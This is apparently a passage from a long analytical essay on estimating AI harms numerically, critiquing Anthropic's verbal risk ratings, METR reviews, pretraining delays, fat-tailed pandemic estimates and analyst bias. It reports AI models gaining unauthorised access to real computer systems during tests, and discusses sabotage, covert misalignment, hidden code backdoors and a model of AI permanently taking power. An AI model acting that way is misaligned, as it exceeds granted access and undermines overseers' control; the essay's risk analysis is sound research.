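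An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the models have strong covert capabilities. If they do, pervasive misalignment has a 10% chance of occurring, and 90% of the harm would get past Anthropic's countermeasures. If they don't, those figures are 0.1% and 20%. Averaging each factor across the two cases and then multiplying gives an expected harm of 0.14% of the possible harm. Multiplying within each case and then averaging gives 0.47%, more than three times as much, and 96% of that comes from the unlikely case.

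Mowshowitz rejects the claim about mitigating pervasive misalignment for a similar reason. He argues that such misalignment stays unknown only if it has escaped detection, in which case Anthropic is unlikely to have mitigated it. Readers can notice this from the wording of the claims, but without numbers they can't tell how much it adds to the total.

### Multiplying words

Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", and calls the conclusion "kind of vibey". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, defines "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10%. Anthropic presumably means a much lower probability when it calls severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but the difference between 5% and 0.005% would matter a great deal.

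The February edition of the same assessment, Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026), contains a hint of how much. It gave priority to forms of sabotage that could raise the probability of a global catastrophe by half or more. A footnote worked out that if AI models did raise it by half, the expected harm would be about half as large as that of the original catastrophe risk. Suppose that the original risk is 10% and that the catastrophe would kill 5 billion people. Sabotage of this kind would then add five percentage points:

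0.05 × 5 billion = 250 million expected deaths

Most people would call the chance of such sabotage very low whether it was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. But the sabotage would account for 250,000 expected deaths in the first case, about twenty times the extra deaths per year in Righetti's scenario, and 250 in the second.

Even when risks are rated in words, the overall risk can't be lower than the risk from any one source. Mowshowitz points out that because Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", the overall risk must be at least "low". Yet Anthropic writes that its arguments "likely still support" an overall rating of "very low". The two ratings are consistent only if the overall rating excludes engineered misalignment.

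Nobody outside Anthropic can say how many "low" risks would add up to a medium one. If "low" covers everything from 0.1% to 1%, for example, three low risks could total anywhere from 0.3%, which is still low, to 3%, which is above the low range.

Mowshowitz's broader objection is that the formula is an "accounting identity". He says it is true by definition, but he doesn't know how anyone would add up the expected harm from individual computations or what they would do with the sum. The objection is fair, but on its own it would also apply to Righetti's split into six factors, which is also true by definition. Splitting a quantity up helps when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Righetti could count graduates, and a laboratory trial later tested another of his factors. Anthropic has comparable evidence on known misalignment because it can watch how its models behave. For unknown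 misalignment, the parts are about as hard to estimate as the whole, so the formula adds little.

### From "very low" to "low"

The ratings began with a trial run in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models in use that summer. Holden Karnofsky, one of its four authors, had argued in 2011 that rough estimates should count for less. In April 2026 Anthropic rated a new model, Mythos Preview, the same way.

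| Date | Models | Risk from misalignment or sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | In use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

The April rating includes a comparison because the scale could not show a small increase. Anthropic evidently thought it could tell that one model was riskier than another, which is useful to know even without a number. But a risk could double several times and still be rated "very low".

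Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the change in August. On 30 July it had disclosed three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks that "very low" would be misleading at best and leans towards "medium". He and Anthropic may disagree about how dangerous the models are, or they may only be using the words differently, and a probability from each would show which.

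Anthropic also retroactively raised its February rating of the risk that its models would help someone make already known chemical or biological weapons, from "very low but not negligible" to "low". By then it had emerged that 133 million exchanges with contractors had run over eleven months without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

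That Anthropic published the correction is to its credit. The 133 million, though, is a measure of exposure, like Altman's 1,500 users a week. The harm depends on how many contractors would have tried to make a weapon. Suppose there were 100,000 of them, each as likely to make an attempt as the science graduates in Righetti's AI scenario, at 0.06 per million people a year:

100,000 × 0.06/1,000,000 = 0.006 attempts a year

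That is one attempt in about 170 years, and most attempts would fail. The gap would matter much more if a terrorist could get round the filters by signing up as a contractor. A calculation like this would let readers argue about how easy that is, but they can't check a change from "very low" to "low".

### What METR's reviewers said

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, has reviewed several parts of these assessments. The February edition rated the risk from automated research, in which AI dangerously speeds up technical progress, as "very low". In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this conclusion, though the conclusion could still have been true.

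*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the misalignment argument in the August edition. The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the text. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but the reviewers report that it removed nothing and that its comments changed none of their conclusions. Even so, reviewers who see only a company's own account of the evidence can test its reasoning much better than its factual claims.

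METR had far more access when it returned to the topic of automated research in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to AI's help with research. Anthropic believed AI was speeding up its work by less than that.

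People can disagree more precisely about the threshold than about the rating. Two people can both say "low" and mean very different probabilities, but if one thinks progress has doubled and the other doesn't, they can look for evidence that would settle it. Anthropic uses other numbers in this part of its assessment too. In one test, models had to find the causes of problems its staff had already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. That figure may be badly chosen, but anyone can check whether a model has reached it.

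### Whether a rating changed a decision

In February Anthropic wrote that, with its low ratings in mind, it believed its AI development so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". The benefit it named was staying in a position to do potentially beneficial things. It quantified neither the harm nor the benefit. One of those ratings has since turned out to be too favourable, and readers can't tell whether correcting it would have changed the result, or what rating would have made Anthropic fail the test.

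Anthropic has since changed some of its practices, but it presented its August improvements as a response to the incidents with its models, not to the new rating. The same incidents lay behind that rating, so the company would probably have made the improvements whatever rating it chose. Mowshowitz noticed a similar problem in the discussion of hidden backdoors in code, where Anthropic writes that it could develop further countermeasures and would pay for them if required. He asks the company to commit in advance to what would make them required.

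The ratings also cover only existing models, while the largest decisions are about models that haven't been built. Evan Hubinger internally reviewed the October 2025 assessment, which rated the risk "very low", and a year later he put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. He can consistently believe both, because nearly all the danger could come from later systems. But a company deciding whether to build those systems can't learn much from a rating of earlier ones.

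In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposes that the law require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and let the government block models whose assessed risk is unacceptable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, supports both ideas but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. An official who blocked a model because its risk was rated "medium" would have to explain to a court what that meant.

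### Six weeks of delay, or two to three days

Amodei's essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced the passage. Anthropic wanted the next generation to meet a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and Amodei wanted the extra weeks mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay, and he mentioned no rating.

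He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress shows a much smaller effect. Its median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though the forecasters think that estimate is slightly too low.

The estimate is so small because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Its staff can go on improving their methods with the models they already have, and the postponed training run will start from better methods. What Anthropic loses during the six weeks is mainly the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers. If the new model would have made research 6% faster, the loss is:

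42 days × (1 − 1/1.06) = 2.4 days

This simplifies a much more detailed model, but it shows what someone has to believe to get a loss of two or three days. If the new model would have made research 50% faster, the loss would be 14 days. And if each generation of models has to finish training before work on the next can begin, every later model also arrives six weeks late, and the loss approaches the full 42 days.

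Repeated waits have a larger effect in the same group's model. Amodei's essay proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
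|---|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

A 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by more than 14 days because it applies again to each new AI model. All these figures come from one model of how AI will speed up its own development, so their agreement doesn't confirm that that model is right.

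In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing progress so that risk prevention could keep up. Gould and Bostock quote his hope that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. By that standard the training delay achieves almost nothing, since two or three days is less than a hundredth of a year. But that figure is a median, and the mean could be higher. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the next model is the first dangerous one, in which case the danger arrives the full 42 days later, and that the delay is otherwise 2.5 days. The median is still 2.5 days, but the mean is about 4.5 days.

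A larger omission is the work Anthropic does during the six weeks. Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to make the model better protected and better aligned, and an estimate of when dangerous capabilities arrive doesn't measure either. If thieves would have stolen the weights in January but can't get past the improved security, the delay has prevented a disaster even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later.

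The short postponement also makes the delay easier to justify, even if each year of waiting for advanced AI costs 60 million lives. If the benefits arrive 2.5 days later, the break-even cut in the chance that AI kills everyone is:

60 million × 2.5/365 ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.005%

This is about a seventeenth of the 0.08 percentage points that a six-week delay to the whole field would need. If the chance of extinction is 10%, Anthropic's security and alignment work has to remove only about 1/2,000 of that risk. That seems achievable, but nobody has published an estimate of how much six weeks of such work reduces the risk.

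The effect on competitors could matter more than either figure. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post supposed that Anthropic might see an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds the most powerful AI first, and 60% if someone else does. On those numbers, a delay that made Anthropic one percentage point less likely to be first would add 0.2 percentage points of risk, forty times the break-even value. If rivals copied the delay instead, Anthropic would keep its position and everyone would gain time for safety work. We can't infer which is more likely from the AI Futures Project's figure of two to three days.

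Another commenter asked whether there had been a real delay. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and needed its computers for the later stages of their training anyway. It would then have given up little in the six weeks, and might have postponed nothing. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, and they could check the original schedule.

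## When rare disasters decide the average

In the example of Anthropic's training delay, a 5% chance of a longer postponement raised the mean from 2.5 days to 4.5. A rare outcome can raise the mean far more in estimates of deaths, because the worst outcome may be thousands of times worse than the typical one. The expected harm then depends mostly on rare disasters, which estimators know least about.

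### From a 90% range to a mean

Righetti's central figure for bioterrorism with AI help is 14,000 deaths a year, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. Suppose that his uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, so that the logarithm of the number of deaths follows a bell curve. The 90% range then spans 3.29 standard deviations of that curve, and its two ends are enough to calculate the standard deviation, σ:

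σ = ln(305,000 ÷ 1,200) ÷ 3.29 = 1.683

The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by e^(σ²/2):

14,000 × e^(1.683²/2) = 14,000 × 4.12 ≈ 58,000 deaths a year

This correction applies only if the 14,000 is a median, as the caption of Righetti's chart indicates. The lognormal shape is also an approximation, since an exactly lognormal distribution with his range would have a median of about 19,000 and a mean of about 79,000.

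If his figure of 2,000 deaths without AI help is also a median with a similar spread, the extra deaths rise from 12,000 a year to about 49,000, and their value at $8.75 million a life rises from $105 billion to more than $430 billion. Totals above 305,000, the top of his range, have only about a 3% chance under this distribution, but they account for about 44% of the 58,000.

The correction grows quickly as the range gets wider.

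| Top of the 90% range ÷ bottom | Mean ÷ median | Share of the mean from the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 17% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 88% |

Righetti's eleven reviewers gave a lower median estimate than he did, 8,000 deaths a year, but a wider range, from 550 to 250,000. The same formula gives a mean of about 45,000. Their median is 43% below his, but their mean is only about 22% below because their greater uncertainty raises it.

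Expected harm can therefore rise without any new evidence of danger. If Righetti kept his median but made his range ten times as wide to admit more uncertainty, from 380 to 960,000, the mean would be about 240,000. Anyone who uses such a mean needs to know how the estimator chose the ends of the range.

Estimates tend to differ most for quantities with no obvious upper limit. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine security experts how AI would change each factor in a model of one type of cyberattack. The answers varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Murray and colleagues publish their totals so that others can dispute them, and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

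### When the cap sets the answer

The mean of a lognormal distribution may be far above the median, but it does settle. Ruling out years with more than 8.2 billion deaths, the whole population of the world, makes almost no difference to the 58,000. Some power laws behave very differently. Suppose that every epidemic kills at least 10,000 people, Righetti's threshold, and that the chance of one killing more than x people is:

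(10,000 ÷ x)^0.5

The exponent, 0.5, sets how quickly large epidemics become rare. Here, an epidemic ten times as large is only about 3.2 times as rare. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds about 3.2 times as much to the average as the step below it, and without a cap the average is infinite. With a cap, integrating over all the permitted sizes gives a simple result, the square root of the smallest size times the largest:

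√(10,000 × 30 million) ≈ 0.55 million deaths

√(10,000 × 8.2 billion) ≈ 9 million deaths

The 30 million cap is Greenblatt's figure for COVID-19. Raising it to the world's population multiplies the mean by more than 16, although the median epidemic still kills about 40,000 people. At Righetti's 1% yearly chance of an epidemic, the higher cap raises the expected toll from about 5,500 deaths a year to 91,000. The lower figure is well below Righetti's own estimate, and the higher one is close to Greenblatt's 100,000.

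The lower cap is hard to defend, since the 1918 influenza killed about 50 million people. But nobody knows how many people a deliberate pandemic could kill before people isolated themselves or the virus ran out of people to infect. A cap of 1 billion would give a mean of 3.2 million. If the exponent were 2, the mean would be about 20,000 under every cap. Anyone who assumes a power law therefore has to defend the exponent and, if it is below 1, the cap as well.

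### Taleb's case against single numbers

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that nobody should make single-number forecasts of quantities like pandemic deaths. They cite earlier work by two of the three that puts the tail exponent for past pandemics below 1. At an exponent of 1 or less, the average of past cases never settles, no matter how many there are. Between 1 and 2 it settles extremely slowly, and as a rule of thumb they treat anything up to 2.5 as unforecastable. At an exponent of 1.13, it takes 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations would for a bell curve. Cirillo's section of *Forecasting* (2020) gives the same thresholds but draws on the same work, so it isn't independent support.

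Contagion produces fat tails because small errors in the growth rate compound into large errors in the number of cases. Suppose an infected person passes the disease to either two or three others, and the rate is the same for everyone but unknown, with both values equally likely. Starting from one case, the tenth round of infection brings 1,024 new cases at a rate of two and 59,049 at a rate of three, for an average of about 30,000. A forecaster who used the average rate, 2.5, would predict about 9,500. Uncertainty about the rate therefore raises the expected number of cases.

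The argument also applies to forecasts of yes-or-no events. A forecaster can be accurate about whether an epidemic will kill more than 100,000 people and still have little idea how many it would kill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biology survey, for example, the specialists' probabilities were compatible with anything from 1,200 to 360,000 extra deaths a year.

Taleb and colleagues would plan for extremes rather than averages, as the Dutch do when they build dykes for the highest plausible seas. They would also require evidence that a contagious, system-wide risk is harmless before anyone accepts it. Planning for extremes is sound advice for pandemics, but engineers still have to choose a height for the dyke by weighing the cost of extra metres against the floods they would prevent. Applying the advice to AI-assisted attacks also requires assuming that engineered epidemics follow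 the same pattern as natural ones. The demand for evidence of harmlessness is less useful when every option has its own fat tail. If advanced AI could help cause a pandemic or help stop one, neither building it nor delaying it meets that standard.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found a similar problem in cost-benefit analysis. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asked how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in a future that might be disastrous. His answer, the "dismal theorem", is that under certain conditions the amount has no upper limit.

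Weitzman's argument starts from the fact that an extra dollar is worth more to a poorer person. Under a common assumption in economics, if consumption fell to a tenth of today's level, an extra unit would be worth 100 times as much. Weitzman then assumes that people must estimate the spread of future outcomes from a limited number of observations. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, uncertainty about its width gives the forecast a fat tail. As disasters get worse, their probability falls more slowly than the value of an extra unit of consumption rises. The worst cases therefore dominate the calculation, and including still worse ones keeps raising the result.

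To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor on consumption. He derives the floor from a quantity like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. If that value is 100 times a person's yearly consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's level, and an extra unit of consumption at that level is worth about 10,000 times as much as now. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%, and the extra unit is worth about a million times as much. Nobody has a good way to choose between these values, and the theorem shows that the choice can decide the result.

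The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) shows, in a simplified version, that the tail must be fat enough, and people's aversion to risk strong enough, for the losses to grow faster than the probabilities shrink. To see how fat the tail of economic disasters is, he examined falls in output in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Most of his estimates of the tail's exponent were between about 2.3 and 4.5. With an exponent of 3, the theorem would need a coefficient of risk aversion of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe and twice the value in Weitzman's example.

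Nordhaus also suggests a practical test. Suppose officials are deciding how far buildings must be from a fault line. They can start with earthquakes that have at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then include those with a 0.1% chance, a 0.01% chance and so on. If the recommended distance settles, the analysis still gives an answer, though rare earthquakes may greatly affect it, but if the distance keeps growing, there is no best policy.

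In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman accepts that real people would not pay an infinite amount, but argues that every way of removing the infinity leaves a large finite number that depends on how the analyst cut off the tail. The power-law example supports him, since both caps give a finite mean but one mean is 16 times the other.

Nordhaus's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the theorem concerns how bad the future might be, whereas a policy's value depends on how much it changes that future. In the power-law example with the higher cap, epidemics that kill fewer than 30 million people make up 98% of all epidemics but only 6% of expected deaths. A safeguard that stopped all of these but none of the larger ones would prevent about 5,400 of the 91,000 expected deaths a year. A safeguard that halved the chance of every epidemic would prevent about 45,000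 deaths a year, even though it would stop only about half as many epidemics.

### Which conditions hold for AI

Deaths among chatbot users don't have this kind of tail. One user's suicide can influence others, but it doesn't usually set off a growing chain of deaths. The figure of 1,400 deaths a week among ChatGPT users therefore won't depend mostly on one week with a million deaths.

AI-assisted pandemics come much closer to the conditions that Taleb and Weitzman describe. Infections multiply, death tolls from past pandemics have a very fat tail, and there are few relevant cases to estimate the probabilities from. Deaths can't exceed the number of people alive, so if analysts count only deaths and value each at a fixed price, the expected loss can't be infinite, as it is in the dismal theorem. The estimate still depends on that cap, however.

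Estimates of harm from human extinction have a different problem, which is that the probability is uncertain. The death toll is known if everyone now alive would die, at 8.2 billion, so a cap on deaths doesn't reduce the uncertainty. Counting future generations makes the size of the loss uncertain too, because it depends on whether the analyst includes the next century's births or 10 quadrillion possible people.

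Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a list of possible catastrophes comparable with climate change, though he thought climate change was more critical. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue that analysts can't list all the catastrophes that advanced AI might cause, let alone give each a probability. They propose that some teams write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the likelihood and cost of each one.

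A total that covers only the listed scenarios omits any that nobody has imagined, so it will be too low if the listed ones are estimated correctly. But those estimates may be wrong, and Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to also restrain pessimism by showing that some vivid scenarios are implausible.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Every estimate so far also depends on the reasoning behind it being sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for including the chance that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

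P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

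Their figure of 1 in 1,000 for the chance of a flaw is low. They cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Hospital staff make dosing errors in 1–2% of cases, even though a mistake can kill. Harm estimates about AI don't look more reliable. Jones's model compares ten years of safety with one year of cost, Bostrom's starts with a death rate more than three times too high, and Righetti's report gives three different values for one factor.

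The formula matters most for reassuring estimates. Suppose a company's safety argument implies a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is about 1 in 20,000. A second, equally reliable and fully independent argument would lower that to about 1 in 290,000, because both arguments would have to be flawed for the higher risk to apply. Several claims in Anthropic's risk report depend on the same assumption, that its models lack strong covert capabilities, so they would protect against error much less than independent arguments would.

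Model error can push a larger estimate up or down. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Righetti's model is badly wrong. If the true yearly chance of an epidemic in that case is 5%, the overall estimate rises from 1% to 1.4%. If it is 0.01%, the estimate falls to 0.9%. Ord and colleagues likewise say that doubts about an argument should lower a high probability. Their formula is a good reason to distrust a claim that a risk is negligible, but it doesn't show that a 10% estimate of extinction is too low.

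### Pulling a rough estimate towards a prior

Another correction is Karnofsky's method, which averages a rough estimate with a prior, weighting each by one over its variance. Harm estimates can be wrong by factors of ten, so it makes sense to do this with logarithms.

Suppose that before reading Greenblatt's post, someone's central guess for deaths from open-weight models was 1,000 a year, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. If they consider his 100,000 equally uncertain, they should settle halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, at 10,000. If they think his error has a standard deviation of a factor of 100, his estimate gets a quarter of the prior's weight:

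(3 + 5 × ¼) ÷ (1 + ¼) = 3.4, and 10^3.4 ≈ 2,500 deaths a year

Here 3 and 5 are the base-ten logarithms of 1,000 and 100,000. The result is a sensible central guess, and it keeps readers from accepting a dramatic number just because someone wrote it down.

Treating Greenblatt's estimate as rougher reduces the expected harm much less than the median. The median falls by three quarters, from 10,000 to 2,500, but the mean falls by less than half, from about 38,000 to 21,000, because greater uncertainty also fattens the tail. Even a reader who ignored his post altogether would be left with the prior's mean of about 14,000. Karnofsky's original example avoided this by using a prior with thin tails, which in effect assumes that extreme outcomes almost never happen.

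A charity evaluator can base a prior on how well earlier programmes worked, but nobody has a comparable record of past releases of dangerous AI models. Someone who started from 10 deaths a year instead of 1,000, and considered Greenblatt's estimate equally uncertain, would end up with a median of 1,000 instead of 10,000. The method should also raise low estimates, so anyone who only shrinks alarming ones is expressing a preference. With the original prior, a company's equally uncertain estimate of 10 deaths a year should go up to 100.

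### Uncertainty inside a chain of probabilities

Uncertainty can also make a headline probability look lower. An entry in an AI risk essay contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 1.6%. It started from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which six things must all happen for AI to take power from humanity permanently. Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk gave probabilities for the steps. Multiplying the steps' probabilities as if each were known exactly gave a risk of 18.7%.

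The entrant then ran a simulation 5,000 times. Each run picked one person's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. A single low answer makes the product low, and the other answers can't raise it because none can exceed 100%. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and around one in twenty gave 50% or more.

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds across those runs. Their ordinary mean was about 9.6%, six times as high. An estimate of expected harm should use the ordinary mean. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the world has a 0.1% or a 20% risk of catastrophe. The overall chance of catastrophe is the ordinary mean, about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.6%, and an insurer who set premiums on that basis would lose money. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, switching from the geometric to the ordinary mean of the runs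 raises the expected toll from about 130 million deaths to 790 million.

A geometric mean can still be a reasonable way to combine different people's forecasts into the group's best single forecast. It reduces the influence of a few extreme answers, and forecasters who have tested it report good results. But the ordinary mean is the right one for anybody who accepts the simulated distribution and wants to know the expected number of deaths.

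Mixing different people's answers also lowers the result. Suppose an optimist gives each of the six steps a 20% chance and a pessimist gives each 95%. Their overall probabilities are 0.006% and 73.5%, with a mean of about 37%. If a simulation draws each step at random from either person, the mean falls to 3.6%, because almost every run contains several of the optimist's low answers. The simulation treats a person's answers to different steps as unrelated, although someone who expects AI to be easy to control probably also expects it to be easy to correct.

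In the survey itself, keeping each person's answers together raised the ordinary mean from 9.6% to 17.3%, close to the 18.7% the entrant had started with. The simulation is still useful because it shows the spread of results. If the risk is probably small but has some chance of being enormous, research that could distinguish these cases is very valuable. The entrant found that the most informative question about the steps was whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to gain power.

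### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal took expected-value reasoning to its limit in his argument for believing in God. If belief has any chance above zero of bringing an infinite reward, its expected value outweighs any finite sacrifice, however small that chance is.

Nordhaus shows that the assumptions behind the dismal theorem can also justify paying to prevent a disaster however unlikely it is. Suppose that $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid that might otherwise reduce everyone's consumption to zero. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, people should pay even when the chance of impact is one in 10^1,000,000. He considers this unrealistic and would treat the outcome as extremely bad but not infinitely so. At $10 million a life, 8.2 billion lives are worth $82,000 trillion, so paying $10 trillion is worthwhile only if the chance of impact is at least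 about 1 in 8,200.

Expected-value calculations can still fail when the numbers are finite but very large. If 10 quadrillion future people count, an action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion saves 10,000 lives in expectation. Nobody can tell whether a particular law or research grant lowers the chance by that much or raises it by the same amount, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the action to its opposite. Karnofsky's method avoids the problem by giving less weight to wilder claims. With his thin-tailed prior, an estimated benefit of 10 with an error of 10 counts for about 0.1, and an estimated benefit of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 counts for only 0.001. A fat-tailed prior can remove that protection.

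High stakes alone do not make concern about extinction from AI a Pascal's wager. The superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is far above the probabilities that regulators already act on, such as the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. The wager becomes a problem when the claimed change in risk is too small for evidence to show whether the risk rises or falls. Greenblatt's case for tolerating open-weight models comes close to that point, since it can depend on a change of one part in 16,000 in the toll from later AI systems.

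## How inputs can follow the wanted conclusion

An estimate can be far too high without any rare disaster in it. Suppose it has six factors, and the estimator sets each one half as high again as the evidence suggests:

1.5⁶ = 11.4

If an estimate multiplies six factors and each is 50% too high, the result is about eleven times too high. If each is double what it should be, the result is 64 times too high. Righetti's model of bioterrorism has six factors, and raising each by 50% would take his estimate from 14,000 deaths a year to about 160,000. A release would have a 30% chance of becoming an epidemic instead of 20%, and an epidemic would kill 3.75 million people instead of 2.5 million. Few readers would object to either number. Only the biologists' operational success would look odd, because it would reach 100%. Dividing every factor by 1.5 would lower the total to about 1,200. Both totals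 are within Righetti's 90% range.

Errors in the inputs distort an estimate most when they all push it in the same direction, as they may when the estimator hopes for a particular answer. Unrelated errors distort it much less, because some of them cancel. If each of the six inputs is wrong by a factor of 1.5 in a random direction, the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7.

### Where a preference can enter

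The simplest way for a wanted conclusion to shape an estimate is through the choice of inputs. For the share of PhD biologists who could make a virus, Righetti found figures from 11% to 75% and chose 20%. An estimator also decides which harms and benefits to count, as the EPA did when it put a dollar value on the costs of its turbine rule but not on the health benefits. The choice of comparison case can matter as much. Greenblatt compared a world with many open models to a world with none, which gives a much higher figure than estimating the effect of one company's decision would.

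Even honest people also tend to stop checking once an answer looks right. An economist who expected the best budget to be far below 8% of GDP would have had more reason to look for the mismatched time units in Jones's model than one who found 8% plausible. Readers can't tell when the checking stopped, because a published estimate lists only the final inputs.

### Many analysts, one set of data

Social scientists have given the same data to many analysts to measure how much an analyst's choices can change a result. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) report on 457 analysts who reanalysed one claim from each of 100 published studies. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Only 34% of the effect sizes closely matched the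 original. The average effect fell from 0.73 standard deviations in the original studies to 0.49 in the reanalyses. The original researchers may have leaned towards large effects, but Aczel and colleagues point out that the new analysts may have leaned towards small ones.

Wide disagreement doesn't prove that anyone wanted a particular answer. For *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The organisers promised co-authorship to every researcher who finished, whatever the result. A quarter of the estimates were still significantly negative and 17% significantly positive, and the researchers' prior beliefs explained little of the spread. In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (2023), Engzell objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses,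 since they had two measures of immigration and six of policy support.

One of the organisers later reanalysed the same data. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, concluded that teams who favoured immigration found more positive effects than teams who opposed it. The raw gap was small, 0.033 on a standardised scale, but grew to 0.085 after they adjusted for the researchers' disciplines and experience. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reply that the result depends on a coding error that in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about their comment, 81 of the 84 versions of the analysis they ran showed no significant effect. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness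 in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was a coding error and see no need for a correction. The best direct evidence that researchers' politics biases their results is therefore sensitive to how one analyses it.

Experiments with AI agents show more of the process, because researchers can record every step. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions, such as whether coffee is good for health, and told all of them to use their best statistical judgement. Each agent fitted ten models a round for ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report. After the first round the two sides had almost identical results. The gap widened over later rounds, and widened again when the agents chose which model to report. On the immigration question, the two sides disagreed even when the researchers had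 shuffled the data to remove any relationship.

An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports. In a sample of 40, most human reviewers agreed that 31 had none. A reader who checks only the finished analysis would therefore usually miss the bias. Miao and colleagues calculate that the agents reproduced 72% of the ideological gap among human teams, but this comparison relies on the disputed immigration data.

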